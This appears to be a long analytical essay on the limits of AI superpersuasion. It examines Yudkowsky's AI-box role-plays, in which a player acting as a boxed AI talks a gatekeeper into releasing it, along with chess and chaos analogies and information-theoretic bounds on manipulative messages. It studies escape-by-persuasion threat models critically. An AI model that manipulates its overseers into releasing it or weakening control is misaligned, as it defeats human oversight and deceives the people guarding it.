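Whoever sets up a thought experiment about persuasion can stipulate the AI's goal. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes their talk of Stockfish "wanting" to win, which is a harmless way to describe a chess program. With a real AI, it would be a substantial assumption that we know what it is trying to achieve, or that it is trying to persuade anyone. The thought experiment also needs a definition of success, because everyone agrees on what checkmate is, but a listener may agree to something and later change their mind.

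The rules are a bigger difference. *Real is rich* lists things a chess player could do in the real world but not on paper, such as annoying the opponent, bribing them with candy, drugging them, or switching the pieces while they look away. A text-only conversation rules out most of these, but the persuader can still say anything, which makes them harder to predict than a chess player and, if anything, more likely to succeed. However, a losing chess player must move even when every move loses and cannot refuse to be checkmated, whereas the rules of conversation always let a listener say no.

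Some chess positions do give the weaker side a lasting defense of this kind, which players call a fortress. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* describes one in which White has extra pieces but no way to use them, and Black can simply move the king around until the fifty-move rule makes the game a draw. Stockfish rates the position as clearly winning for White, although a human can see that it is drawn. As long as Black keeps shuffling, no amount of playing strength will win it. (Strength can't overcome every material disadvantage either: the amateur titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, lost only one game in ten when Stockfish started without its queen.)

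A sceptic who says "I can always just say no" is claiming to have what chess players call a fortress, a position that holds however well the opponent plays. This defense is better than people usually think, but as the other speaker in Yudkowsky's dialogue pointed out, a persuader can change what the listener wants. A chess fortress doesn't have this weakness, because the pieces have no wants to change.

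An imagined superintelligence most obviously lacks a track record. In *Belief in Intelligence*, another post from 2008, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is a better player than some lesser grandmaster when he would guess the same moves for both. He answers that he expects Kasparov to win. A reader replied that this expectation rests on Kasparov's record of beating ordinary masters: "Knowing that he can, we can predict that he will." Without a record, a listener can't tell Deep Blue from RandomBlue. A baffling remark from an AI may be part of a plan that nobody else can see, or it may just be a poor remark.

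A record of beating human persuaders would be less useful for prediction than a chess record, because the listener is not a weaker player of the same game. Suppose the best human persuader wins over 1 in 1,000 people who have resolved to refuse, and a superintelligence wins over 5. The superintelligence would win any long contest against the human but still fail with 995 of every 1,000 listeners. Being better than every human sets a lower bound, which may be low, on what the superintelligence could achieve.

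We therefore can't predict success from a goal and great ability alone, because the goal also has to be achievable with the means available. Yudkowsky's other example in *Belief in Intelligence* is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict the turns, but he can predict the arrival if the friend wants to get him there, plans well enough and knows the city. The prediction also requires a road to the airport, which Yudkowsky doesn't mention because real cities nearly always have one. The reader who brought up Kasparov's record compared the drive to a thermostat, which lets us predict a room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. That prediction fails on a very cold night if the heater is too small, however good the thermostat is.

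The supplement's claim that smarter AIs will more predictably reach their destinations needs the same condition. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* is more careful. Its author would bet their life savings on the chess program AlphaZero against all the world's grandmasters working together, but concludes that "superintelligence is not omnipotence".

Whether persuasion can succeed at all depends on the listener and the request, and people disagree about how much skill alone can achieve. *Levels of superpersuasion* suggests that much human persuasion may depend on what the persuader has to offer, such as a ride in a nice car or a well-paid job, so an AI with only words might have limited success. But the post also points out that charismatic leaders have given some people entirely new goals.

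In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that most tasks are unlike chess. In chess, humans are limited by their computing power, so a faster machine can far outperform them, while in a task like writing the limits lie in the task itself. He and his co-author Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, says that events have falsified Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about persuasion or soon will, and offers the history of chess as a parallel for what may happen to their argument. The 5.9-point lead over professional fundraisers that Clark reported is evidence that the best humans had not reached the ceiling in that task, but it doesn't show how much higher the ceiling is.

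## Yudkowsky's quiz: what can be known in advance

While drafting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2024, Yudkowsky wrote a dialogue in the form of a quiz show. He left it out of the book and later posted it on a web forum, apparently in 2026. Two contestants, Soberskeptic and Oldhand, have to answer the question "Can a superintelligence do THAT?" Soberskeptic first calls the contest ridiculous, arguing that nobody can know what a superintelligence could do "in advance of empirical observation".

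This is a more practical version of the unimaginability objection. Soberskeptic insists only that we have to see what a superintelligence can do before we make claims about its abilities, and doesn't mind that we can't think its thoughts. The chess examples don't fully answer this, because chess programs have a track record, which an imagined superintelligence lacks. Yudkowsky answers that we can often work out the least it could do, and sometimes the most, without a track record.

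People in other fields have worked out limits before running a test. Idle Words describes how physicists at Los Alamos had to decide in 1945 whether the first atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire by starting a self-sustaining reaction in its nitrogen. They calculated that the margin of safety was satisfactory, and they could trust this answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Soberskeptic's rule is therefore too strict as a general principle, though it is harder to say whether we understand people well enough to work out the limits of persuasion in advance.

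### What humans and algae have already done

Three of the questions are about computer security, and each answer relies on something human researchers had already done. Soberskeptic gets two of them wrong, including one about a program that could get around a mathematical proof because real hardware doesn't always behave as the proof assumes. By the third, Soberskeptic expects such a trick and answers correctly.

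The host also asks how small a solar-powered factory could be if it had to build a copy of itself from raw materials, with no outside help, and how quickly it could do so. Soberskeptic suspects that someone has published a theoretical design for one about ten meters on a side that copies itself in a week or so, but that in reality it would break whenever it rained. Oldhand says less than a micron (a thousandth of a millimeter) and less than an hour.

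The host then points out that a tree is a solar-powered factory that copies itself, mostly out of air and water. Oldhand adds that small algal cells are close to a micron across, and that the fastest copy themselves in about six hours. *E. coli* bacteria need only 20 minutes, but Oldhand doesn't count them because they depend on compounds that other living things make.

The argument from precedent goes like this:

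1. Something less capable than a superintelligence has done a certain thing under certain conditions.
2. Under the same conditions, a superintelligence would be at least as good at it.
3. So a superintelligence could do it too.

This works well for the security feats. Human researchers managed them with human brains and ordinary equipment, so a superintelligence should manage them too, provided it has the same equipment and access.

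The algal cell is a different kind of precedent. Natural selection is not a slightly dim engineer whom a superintelligence would obviously outdo. It had billions of years and a planet's worth of trials. The cell proves that physics allows a self-copying factory of that size, but not that any mind could design one from scratch by next year. (A superintelligence might not need to start from scratch. The part of a cell that makes proteins can in principle make any protein if it gets the right instructions, so a designer could modify existing cells.)

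Oldhand's answer also goes beyond the evidence from algae, which supports a size of about a micron and a copying time of about six hours. For a time under an hour, Oldhand relies partly on theoretical analyses of tiny machines that nobody has built. Soberskeptic had already refused to accept that kind of evidence. Oldhand may well be right, but that part of the answer is a forecast rather than a lower bound.

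A lower bound leaves open how much more is possible, and Yudkowsky has long thought the answer is a great deal. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) he argued that the distance between a "village idiot" and Einstein looks large only because we never meet minds outside that range. Both have the same brain parts, and a chimpanzee couldn't tell them apart. *The Problem*, a 2025 essay he co-wrote, uses the game of Go to argue that human ability is not a natural ceiling, although one reader complained that the passage badly overstated its case.

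These are reasons to expect that some minds could be much smarter than Einstein. They are weaker reasons to expect that such minds would be much better at any given task, because how much two brain designs differ is a poor guide to how much their achievements differ. Einstein's brain had much the same design as everyone else's, yet he achieved far more than most people.

### Faster than light

One question in the quiz has the opposite purpose. The host asks whether a superintelligence could cross astronomical distances much faster than light. Soberskeptic guesses not, but says nobody can know, since today's physics could be wrong just as the physics of 200 years ago was. Oldhand says flatly that it couldn't. This astonishes Soberskeptic, who expected Oldhand, as the believer, to say superintelligences can do anything.

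Oldhand's main reason is that our best physical theories forbid it. The dialogue also offers an argument from astronomy, which is meant to hold even for someone who doubts the theories:

1. If fast enough travel were practical, some civilization would have used it to spread across the universe.
2. We would then see signs of this, such as mined asteroids or stars surrounded by solar panels. Or we wouldn't be here, because someone would have taken our planet before we evolved.
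3. We are here, and we see no such signs.
4. So travel much faster than light is probably not practical.

Population growth alone would not stop a species from filling the universe. Oldhand imagines a species in which two parents have four children every hundred years, so the population doubles each century. If travel were instant, ten billion such people would need fewer than 50 doublings, or less than 5,000 years, to have one person for every star in the observable universe.

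The age of the Sun is also relevant. Some small, dim stars will shine for trillions of years, so if life can arise around them, most opportunities for life are in the far future. Yet we live near the beginning. Yudkowsky's explanation is that colonizers eventually take all the free planets, so species like ours can only appear early. If colonizers could travel faster than light, they would take the planets sooner, and we should expect to live even earlier.

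Readers of the dialogue attacked nearly every part of this argument. Several pointed out that life may be extremely rare, so travel at a thousand times the speed of light could be possible even if nobody has been around to do it. A defender replied that if life were so unlikely, we should expect to find ourselves in a much older universe, which would have had more time to produce us. Others noticed that faster-than-light travel would make us expect a younger universe, so the two effects could offset each other and fit a universe of about the age we see. We therefore can't use the Sun's age to rule out fast travel unless we know roughly how common life is.

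One reader wondered about a drive that could reach other stars but not other galaxies. The reader also doubted that small, dim stars can support complex life. If they can't, the Sun is not early among the stars suitable for it.

Another dispute was whether being early is evidence of anything. Suppose that life can arise only early in one kind of universe, and both early and late in another. If both kinds contain equally many early observers, an early observer is equally likely to turn up in either, so being early is no evidence of which kind they are in. This argument depends on how likely you were to exist at all in each universe. People who instead treat themselves as a random draw from everyone who ever lives reach a different answer, and philosophers have argued for decades about which is right.

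The astronomical argument therefore somewhat supports the light-speed limit, but it is too weak to justify Oldhand's flat "No". One reader called it the odd one out in the quiz because it gives a reason to think something is very unlikely, while the other answers point to things someone has done.

The method survives if this example fails. A very well-tested theory still supports the limit, and the Los Alamos physicists reached their answer without relying on the evidence of empty skies. Without the astronomical argument, Oldhand mainly loses an independent check on the theory, and so should say "almost certainly not". That is still far more than Soberskeptic thought anyone could know. Oldhand's answer also shows that someone can be very worried about superintelligence without thinking its abilities are unlimited.

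### Pinball and the limits of prediction

Limits on prediction are more relevant to a superintelligence's persuasive power than limits on its travel speed, which have little to do with persuasion. A persuader who can't foresee how people will react has trouble planning.

The research group AI Impacts has investigated such limits. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) consider a mind with as much intelligence and computing power as you like, restricted only by the laws of physics. They chose this mind because a lesser one couldn't do anything that it can't.

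Heninger and Johnson begin with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence that knew every force and every position in nature, and for which "nothing would be uncertain". They reply that many systems are chaotic, meaning that small errors in what you know about them grow exponentially. Weather is the standard example. After about ten days, the best simulations do worse than guessing from the local historical climate.

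AI Impacts worked through a simple case, a physicist's version of pinball. A ball moves without friction among three disks of radius R = 2 cm, set in a triangle with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. The player launches the ball and wants it to bounce between the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose the ball approaches a disk along a line that passes a distance b from its center. It strikes the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. If you are wrong about b by a tiny amount db, you are wrong about θ by db/(R cos θ), and wrong about the ball's outgoing direction by twice that. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, your error has grown to at least

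2L × db/(R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) × db = 5 db

because cos θ is never more than 1. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least five, so after N bounces it is at least 5^N times what it was at the start.

An initial error the width of an atom, about 10^−10 meters, grows to about 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disk, so you no longer know whether the ball will hit the next one. Starting with a smaller error wouldn't help for long, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's speed less certain as its position becomes more certain. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimeter can predict its path for about three bounces, and one who is a million times more precise can predict only about nine more.

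AI Impacts concluded that if you can't predict what will happen, you can't plan a strategy that does consistently well. Readers objected strongly to this step. AI Impacts had itself noted that good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and repeatedly send it up the same ramp, so they spend little time in the chaotic part of the table. One reader took this as a refutation, saying that professionals can keep a ball in play for days, until they are too tired to continue.

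In the calculation, the player also makes only one decision, at the launch. Someone who could watch the ball and nudge it after every bounce would only need to predict one bounce at a time, so the errors would never build up. Engineers control hot plasma in fusion experiments in roughly this way, using systems that are very fast but not especially intelligent. A player who cared only about the score might also open the machine and change the number on the display.

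So chaos severely limits an agent that must act once and then wait, but not necessarily one that can keep correcting its course or avoid chaotic situations. A persuader in a conversation can correct its course because it learns something from every reply. The pinball result is therefore a reason to doubt stories in which a superintelligence says one sentence that causes a particular person to do a particular thing months later, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could steer a long conversation.

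It is also unclear how chaotic people are. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave either chaotically or non-chaotically. They don't know whether tiny uncertainties in the brain grow until they affect what a person does, or die out first. They think some important aspects of human behavior are probably inherently unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain "precise, long-term control" over someone.

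Many persuaders don't need to predict exactly how each listener will respond. Heninger and Johnson accept that we can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when we can't predict its details, although in some systems the statistics also shift unpredictably. An AI that sent a million people the same appeal might know roughly how many would agree without knowing which ones. Unpredictability also gives a listener little protection against a persuader who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, and no one can foresee which attempt will work, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works is about 63%.

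### Is a brain like insecure software?

In the final question, the host asks what a superintelligence could cause to happen inside a human mind by talking to the person. By now Soberskeptic has learned how the quiz works, and lists what humans have done by talking: con artists take people's money, politicians win votes, and prophets start religions. But Soberskeptic says there is no evidence that any mind could do better. Perhaps some secret series of words would work on a particular person, but that doesn't mean a superintelligence could find it by reading their social media profile.

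This is a good point, and Oldhand can't answer it with the quiz. Human persuaders give us a lower bound, but nobody has a theory of human minds that gives an upper one. So Oldhand asks Soberskeptic to stop picturing a very persuasive human and to imagine something more like a computer security expert, who looks at a brain as a system of parts and searches for inputs that will make it do something useful.

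Oldhand then suggests what a secure brain would look like. It would never accept an invalid argument, never get into a state that harms its owner or others, and never share a systematic error that lets a bad idea spread from person to person. Human brains fail all these conditions so badly that people have trouble imagining a brain that met them.

Soberskeptic replies that people are ornery and can decide not to believe anything the superintelligence wants them to believe. Oldhand answers that a superintelligence might want its listener to believe that, because someone who thinks no words can harm them will go on listening without taking precautions. This shows that stubbornness can be useful to a persuader, but Soberskeptic already held this belief before the conversation, so it isn't an example of a persuader giving someone a new belief. The dialogue ends by pointing to the "AI-box experiment",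 the role-plays on which Yudkowsky made bets.

The comparison with software assumes, among other things, that a flaw gives an attacker control. Oldhand's conditions are so strict that failing them proves little. A person who falls for an invalid argument about vitamins has failed them, but won't necessarily hand over their house keys. Input alone can certainly make a brain malfunction. In 1997, flashing lights in an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* sent more than 600 Japanese viewers to hospital, many of them with seizures. Security experts would call this a crash, and making a program crash is usually much easier than making it do what you want. The cartoon also used light rather than words.

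The comparison also assumes that the persuader can find the flaws. Someone attacking a program can often get a copy of it, try millions of inputs, and restart it whenever an attempt fails. A persuader can't restart a listener, who may remember the failed attempt and become suspicious. A sufficiently detailed model of the listener would solve this problem, and Oldhand stipulates that the superintelligence has one, including which brain areas are doing what at that moment. That is a lot to stipulate, particularly if the superintelligence has only text to go on. An AI that talks to millions of people could instead try things on some of them and use what works on others. But people differ from each other in ways that copies of a program don't, so what works on one person may fail on the next.

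Without a way to check these assumptions, there is no obvious limit to how far the analogy can be extended. One reader of the dialogue said they couldn't rule out images that would make the viewer's neurons produce chemicals that eventually turn the viewer's cells into controllable nanotechnology. Strictly speaking, no one can rule this out, but nothing we know about human history or algae suggests that it is possible.

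An experiment would be better evidence than more stories about confidence tricks, because everyone already agrees that people can be fooled. A persuader would study each participant closely, write a message to get them to do something they have said they won't do, and predict the result. The experimenters would give some people the message written for them and others a message written for somebody else. If the personal messages worked far better, and worked better still as the persuader's model of each person improved, brains would look more like software that a good enough analyst can break. If success levelled off while the models kept improving, Soberskeptic would have some evidence that there is a ceiling. The experimenters would also warn some participants beforehand, since a trick that still works on people who expect it would be much closer to what Oldhand has in mind.

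## The AI-box role-plays and the claim that nothing could persuade me

Yudkowsky's bets with real people were a much cruder test than this. He played the boxed AI himself, and only the players know what they said. If even a human could talk his way out, the sceptics would have to admit they were bad at judging what could persuade them.

Yudkowsky (2002) announced the first two games to a mailing list in *AI-Box Experiments*. On the accompanying page of rules, he claims that "a transhuman can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". He writes the sceptic's claim as "I can't imagine how even a real transhuman AI could persuade me" to release it "once I've made up my mind".

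Both claims could be false. Taking over a mind is much harder than getting someone to open a box, so even if nobody can take over a mind by text, the sceptic could still be wrong to think that nothing would persuade them to open the box. The games are mostly evidence about the sceptic's claim. When a list member asked what the games could prove, Yudkowsky (2002) answered that people kept saying they couldn't imagine anything that would convince them, and that the point was "to show that they are wrong".

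### The rules

One person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, who has sole power to release it. They talk in a private text chat for at least two hours. The gatekeeper can resist with good arguments, bad arguments or flat refusal, and can drop out of character, but has to keep talking until the two hours are up. The AI player can lie but can't offer or threaten anything outside the game, except for a small agreed sum that the gatekeeper receives for not releasing the AI.

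The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily lets the AI out. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the right words doesn't count, and neither does getting them to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. The players publish only the result, unless both agree to say more. A gatekeeper who gives in has to announce it personally, so the AI player can't claim a win that the gatekeeper denies.

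Yudkowsky wrote down most of these rules only after the second game. The only agreed rules in the first two games were secrecy and the two-hour minimum. He says he followed the AI player's rules in both games anyway, and that he wishes he had thought of the gatekeeper's rules sooner.

Yudkowsky wasn't trying to design a fair game. He told another list member that if the AI player had turned out to have no chance, "that would have been a fair answer to the question" (Yudkowsky, 2002). This seems too generous to his opponents. If he had lost both games, he could reasonably have said that a superintelligence would do better. His losses could hardly have proved a sceptic right, even though a single win could prove one wrong.

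### Three wins and two losses

In March 2002 Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper, with $10 at stake, and let Yudkowsky out. In July David McFadzean did the same, with $20 at stake. McFadzean knew about the first result but still couldn't imagine what would persuade him. The second game lasted about four hours, though a gatekeeper only has to stay for two.

The rules page lists only these two games. In *Shut up and do the impossible*, Yudkowsky reports three more, which he played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He checked that they could afford to lose the money. He won the first, lost the next two, and then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

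His record is three wins and two losses. Retellings often leave out the losses. The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* (2025) says that at least two gatekeepers opened the box and that the AI had "only two hours" to win its freedom, but doesn't mention that anyone held out.

The later games differed from the early ones in at least two ways. Yudkowsky thought the later gatekeepers were merely curious, not sincerely convinced that a superintelligence would fail to persuade them. They also stood to lose thousands of dollars by giving in, whereas Russell and McFadzean had only missed out on $10 or $20. Yudkowsky beat both of the convinced gatekeepers, who had little at stake, and one of the three curious ones, who had a lot at stake. Overconfident people may be easier to persuade, or people may resist harder when they have more money to lose. The difference could also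 be luck, and five games are too few to tell which explanation is right.

### What a failed search is worth

Yudkowsky's intended argument goes roughly like this:

1. The gatekeeper can't imagine anything that even a superintelligence could say to get out.
2. A human says something that gets him out.
3. So there were words that would work, although the gatekeeper couldn't imagine them.
4. So being unable to imagine such words is poor evidence that there are none.

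He compares the gatekeeper's attempt to imagine the words to "a search that hasn't yet turned up a path". How much a failed search tells you depends on how likely you were to find the thing if it was there. Suppose you start out thinking it equally likely that some words would persuade you and that none would. You try to think of some and fail. If there are none, you were certain to fail. If there are some, but you would have thought of them only one time in twenty, you had a 95% chance of failing anyway. The probability that there are none should then rise from 50% to

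0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95)

or about 51%. You have learned almost nothing. But if you were looking for a winning move in noughts and crosses, and would have spotted one 99 times in 100, the same calculation gives 99%.

If the reported results are honest, they suggest that searching for words that would persuade you is more like the first case. Russell and McFadzean had imagined a superintelligence with every advantage and could think of nothing it could say to persuade them, yet a human persuaded them within a few hours.

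A fairly small number of games can support this point about confidence. A single win by the person playing the AI refutes the claim that no human could talk their way out of the box, even if later games are lost. One or two wins are weaker evidence that gatekeepers' confidence is unreliable in general. Some gatekeepers who can't imagine losing will go on to win, and their way of judging could fail now and then and still be right most of the time.

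A more recent player, a software engineer who writes as Datawitch, reports a similar experience in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. At first, Datawitch dismissed the idea of playing against a housemate, Ra, because losing to another human seemed impossible, even if a superintelligence could win. Datawitch later agreed to play and, after about four hours of typing in separate rooms, let Ra out.

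Datawitch concludes that a very confident prediction that turns out wrong calls for an equally large change of mind. That seems right for the prediction itself. But Datawitch also became more convinced of having "no chance" against a real superintelligence, and one game is much weaker evidence for that, because it sets a lower bound but gives no success rate.

We can't estimate a human success rate from the five games either. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, three wins out of five would give a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95%. They weren't a random sample, because Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only people who advocated keeping an AI in a box and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. That is a sensible way to test their claim, but these people may differ from everyone else in other ways. His later opponents also approached him themselves, offering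 money.

Adding other people's games would help less than you might expect, because people who win easily as gatekeeper have little reason to write about it. Several people who commented on Datawitch's post had won easily in that role, and one of them raised the possibility of publication bias. Suppose people play 200 games and the AI player wins 10. If every losing gatekeeper posts about the game but only one in ten winning gatekeepers does, readers will see 10 wins for the AI and 19 for the gatekeeper, and will think the AI wins about a third of the time instead of one game in twenty.

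### Secret transcripts

Yudkowsky has never published the conversations. He explained that he didn't want people to read them and say they wouldn't have been convinced, because it is harder to talk yourself into feeling safe when you don't know what happened to the gatekeeper (Yudkowsky, 2002). This reasoning has some merit, since the words were chosen to persuade the gatekeeper rather than a later reader.

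But the secrecy also hides what we would need to interpret a win. Ron Garret, a commenter who later played the AI and lost, called secret data "anathema to science" and thought a private payment to the gatekeeper was a much more likely explanation than persuasion. Yudkowsky says he bribed nobody and used no clever trick. One of his opponents, apparently Russell Wallace, also said they had kept to the spirit of the rules. Garret asked how anyone could know this was true, or even that Wallace existed. Wallace also seems to have been one of the two gatekeepers who held out, so he can't vouch for what happened in the games Yudkowsky won.

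A win can be misleading even if nobody cheated. Another explanation, which Garret found "pretty compelling", was that a gatekeeper might give in to get people interested in the dangers of AI. Because the decision would be voluntary, it would count as a win. But it wouldn't show whether the same person would release a real AI, since someone who worries about AI has a reason to lose the game and an even stronger reason to keep a real AI locked up.

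Datawitch's loss makes it less likely that every win depended on a private arrangement with Yudkowsky. It is weaker evidence against the other explanation, because Datawitch also took the dangers of AI seriously before playing, and that conversation is secret too.

Publishing transcripts would have drawbacks. Datawitch said things in the game that were too personal to post, and thinks the conversation would have gone differently without privacy. Someone replying to *About the AI-Box experiment* (2011), a critical post by forum member Timwi, pointed out that a transcript could also be forged. A commenter on Datawitch's post suggested a compromise in which a trusted third party reads the conversation and publicly answers a few questions, such as whether the gatekeeper took a bribe or gave in to promote AI safety. This would have answered most of Garret's complaint without revealing the conversation,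 and it is a pity that Yudkowsky didn't do something like it in 2002.

### Nothing was in the box

A gatekeeper who loses the game doesn't release anything dangerous. In an exchange with Yudkowsky (2002), Hal Finney admired the results but wondered how committed the gatekeepers had really been. They said they were firmly committed, but he asked what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds. He proposed that other people question the gatekeeper in public before the game and offer reasons to keep the AI in, so that readers could judge the gatekeeper's commitment. Yudkowsky liked the idea and added it to his page, though he doesn't mention any such questioning in his account of the later games.

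This objection weakens the claim about superintelligence much more than the claim about imagination. Many sceptics thought even the *game* was impossible to lose. Yudkowsky quotes a forum user who was baffled that anyone could give in when they could just type "No" every few minutes while reading other web pages. Datawitch had been equally sure. These people knew that a human was playing the AI and that nothing would escape, and they still expected the gatekeeper to win. They misjudged the game itself, so it doesn't matter for the claim about imagination that a real AI would be different.

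The differences between the game and a real case matter a great deal if we want to know what a real guard would do. Datawitch defends the comparison on the grounds that the game is also much harder for the AI player, who is only human and has a few hours, while a real guard might have to hold out for eight hours a day, indefinitely. Datawitch accepts that these differences might not balance. They are hard to compare because nobody knows how much more stubborn people become when they believe that lives depend on it. A real guard might also have more to gain by opening the box, if the AI seemed friendly and useful.

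The gatekeeper knows that a human is playing the AI, which could help either side. The gatekeeper can dismiss a promised cure for cancer because the other player doesn't have one. The rules require the gatekeeper to accept that the cure works within the game, but can't make anyone feel what they would feel if it were real. But the gatekeeper may also feel sorry for a human who has worked hard all evening, or want to please a friend.

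One of Datawitch's commenters suggested looking at prisons, where inmates have every reason to talk the staff into releasing them and nearly always fail. Another replied that escapes are less rare than people think, but the examples were of prisoners who got away from their guards, not of guards who let them go. Prison cases at least involve real consequences and leave public records. In 2015, two convicted murderers escaped from a prison in Dannemora, New York, using tools smuggled in by an employee they had given a lot of attention for months. So people can sometimes persuade others who have a great deal to lose. But this took months of meeting in person, and if such cases are as rare as they seem, the success rate for ordinary humans is very low.

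Larger stakes would be another improvement. Two commenters offered to play gatekeeper and risk $10,000 against an AI player's $1,000, which would be profitable on average for an AI player with more than a 1 in 11 chance of winning. Games like these would show whether gatekeepers still give in when it costs them a lot of money. They would also show whether AI players believe they can persuade a gatekeeper. One commenter considered the offer but declined, expecting to lose.

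### An AI that can do anything

Timwi's main complaint is that the rules give the AI unlimited powers. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and both players treat the cure as real. Timwi argues that the AI player could likewise claim to have written a text that makes this particular gatekeeper open the box, and both players would have to treat that as real too. The AI would then win in seconds, and nobody would learn anything.

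This objection to the games fails because the gatekeeper has the final say on what the rules mean, can accept the cure and still refuse to release the AI, and loses only by actually deciding to release it. One person who replied to Timwi suggested a more precise rule, that the AI can produce only what both players agree it could produce. A sceptic doesn't agree that any text would take over their mind, so the AI player has to persuade them in the ordinary way.

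The complaint is much stronger as an objection to the larger argument. Timwi points out that Yudkowsky doesn't define "transhuman". If the word just means having more intellectual potential than a human, transhumans are to us as we are to cats, and we can't take over a cat's mind by sending it messages it can understand. (A defender could reply that cats have no language, which gives a persuader few ways to influence them.) If the word means having whatever abilities it takes to persuade a gatekeeper, a transhuman gets out by definition.

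No result can count against an argument that moves between these meanings. If the gatekeeper gives in, a defender can say this shows how insecure humans are. If the gatekeeper refuses, the defender can say that the AI player was only human or, if a real AI played, that it wasn't transhuman enough. Yudkowsky can avoid this by saying in advance how capable the AI is, what it knows about the gatekeeper, how long they talk, and how often it should succeed. For example, he might predict that an AI that outperforms large groups of human experts at other tasks would persuade at least half of gatekeepers who had resolved to refuse and had $10,000 to lose. The AI would have four hours of text conversation and no prior knowledge of the gatekeepers. If it persuaded only one in fifty, the prediction would be wrong. Researchers who run controlled trials of AI persuaders have to settle most of these details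 before they start.

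## Caplan's ten words: persuasion through a narrow channel

The economist Bryan Caplan made a prediction about a much narrower channel than a four-hour chat. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, he said he was confident that no intelligence in the universe could construct ten words that would make him take his own life. "Words don't work that way," he added. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, agreed, though he worries about AI far more than Caplan does.

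Caplan doubts that a few words can do much to a person, however clever their author. He was impressed by AI itself, and in the same interview he describes his jaw dropping when GPT-4 got an A on his labour economics exam, three months after an earlier model got a D. His general claim is that no short message could make someone act against their strongest interest. A milder case would be a note from a stranger that makes a pensioner sign away her house.

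Short messages can have drastic effects. Many parents would risk their lives if they believed the ten words "Your house is on fire and your daughter is inside." But the message works because the parent already loves the daughter more than their own safety, so it doesn't turn them against what they care about most. The sender also has to know that there is a daughter and reach the parent before they can check. An even shorter military order can send soldiers to their probable deaths, but it relies on years of training. Reynolds's fatal word in "Understand" also depended on preparation. Caplan presumably meant ten words without any preparation, which makes his claim much more plausible.

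### Counting the messages

Suppose the persuader has a vocabulary of 20,000 words. The number of possible ten-word messages is

20,000^10 ≈ 10^43

and choosing one of them is equivalent to making about 143 yes-or-no choices, because log₂(10^43) ≈ 143. In other words, the message can carry at most 143 bits of information. Nearly all of these messages are gibberish. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that ordinary English carries roughly one bit per letter, which would leave something like 10^16 or 10^17 messages that read like normal sentences.

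Let p(m) be the probability that the listener does what the persuader wants after reading message m. At least one of the 10^43 possible ten-word messages must have the highest p(m), because the number of messages is finite. But even that probability could be very low. The best ten words for getting a pensioner to sign away her house might work one time in a billion.

Having 10^43 messages to choose from doesn't guarantee that one of them will work. Suppose, for illustration, that the strength of each message is an independent draw from a bell curve. The best of 1,000 messages would typically be about 3.2 standard deviations stronger than average, and the best of 10^43 would be about 14. So having 10^40 times as many messages makes the best one only about four times as strong, measured from the average. If it takes a message 50 standard deviations above average to move the listener, almost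 certainly none of them will.

The persuasiveness of real messages may not follow a bell curve. A few, like the one about the fire, might be far stronger than almost all the others, in which case a thorough search would help much more. We can't tell from the number of possible messages whether this is so, because that number is the same whether the listener is gullible, stubborn or impossible to persuade.

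### Existing, being findable, and being findable from here

As Soberskeptic pointed out in the quiz, even if some message would work, a persuader might have no way to find it. trevor1, a forum user, writes that "somewhere in languagespace" there should be 50 to 200 words that convince more than 30% of people that the welfare of wild animals is really important, then adds, "A superintelligence could generate this." That may well be true, since the request is modest and the message is fairly long, but it doesn't follow from the existence of such a message.

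A computer that tested a trillion ten-word messages per second would need more than 10^23 years to try them all. A good persuader would instead use an understanding of people to rule out almost all of them. Whether it could find the right message therefore depends on how well it understands people and whether it has any way to test its guesses.

The persuader also has to find the message using what it knows about *this* listener. Suppose one message in a billion would work on any given person, the message differs from person to person, and general psychology gives no hint about which it is. The persuader then needs about 30 bits of information about the listener to find it, because log₂(1,000,000,000) ≈ 30. In general, if a fraction f of messages would work, the persuader needs log₂(1/f) bits.

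A single page of someone's writing contains far more than thirty bits, so anyone who hopes that a superintelligence would be short of raw data about them is probably mistaken. But the data has to include the right thirty bits. Ten years of a man's posts about football might not reveal whether he has a daughter, however long a superintelligence thought about them. *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* makes the similar point that no mind can know what is in a cupboard without looking, but adds that such limits can matter less in practice than they seem to. An AI that knows what pictures usually look like can rebuild an image from surprisingly little data, and a persuader that knows what people are usually like might fill in much of a listener's character in the same way.

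A conversation makes the search easier because the persuader can ask about the daughter. Caplan's ten words allow no questions and no second attempt, so he has ruled out more than a long speech. (Researchers can measure how much such limits cost by making an AI write shorter messages or reply more slowly, and some of the 2026 experiments against expert persuaders did this.)

### Five levels of persuasion

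The 2026 forum post *Levels of superpersuasion* quotes Caplan's claim, and its author is inclined to agree with it. The author then asks how persuasive an AI could be using only text or sound, and sets out five levels, the fourth in two parts, with a case for and against each level.

| Level | What the AI could do | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Persuade people of some things, but less well than a friend or a decent salesman | AI seems to be there already | People know it is a machine and can close the laptop |
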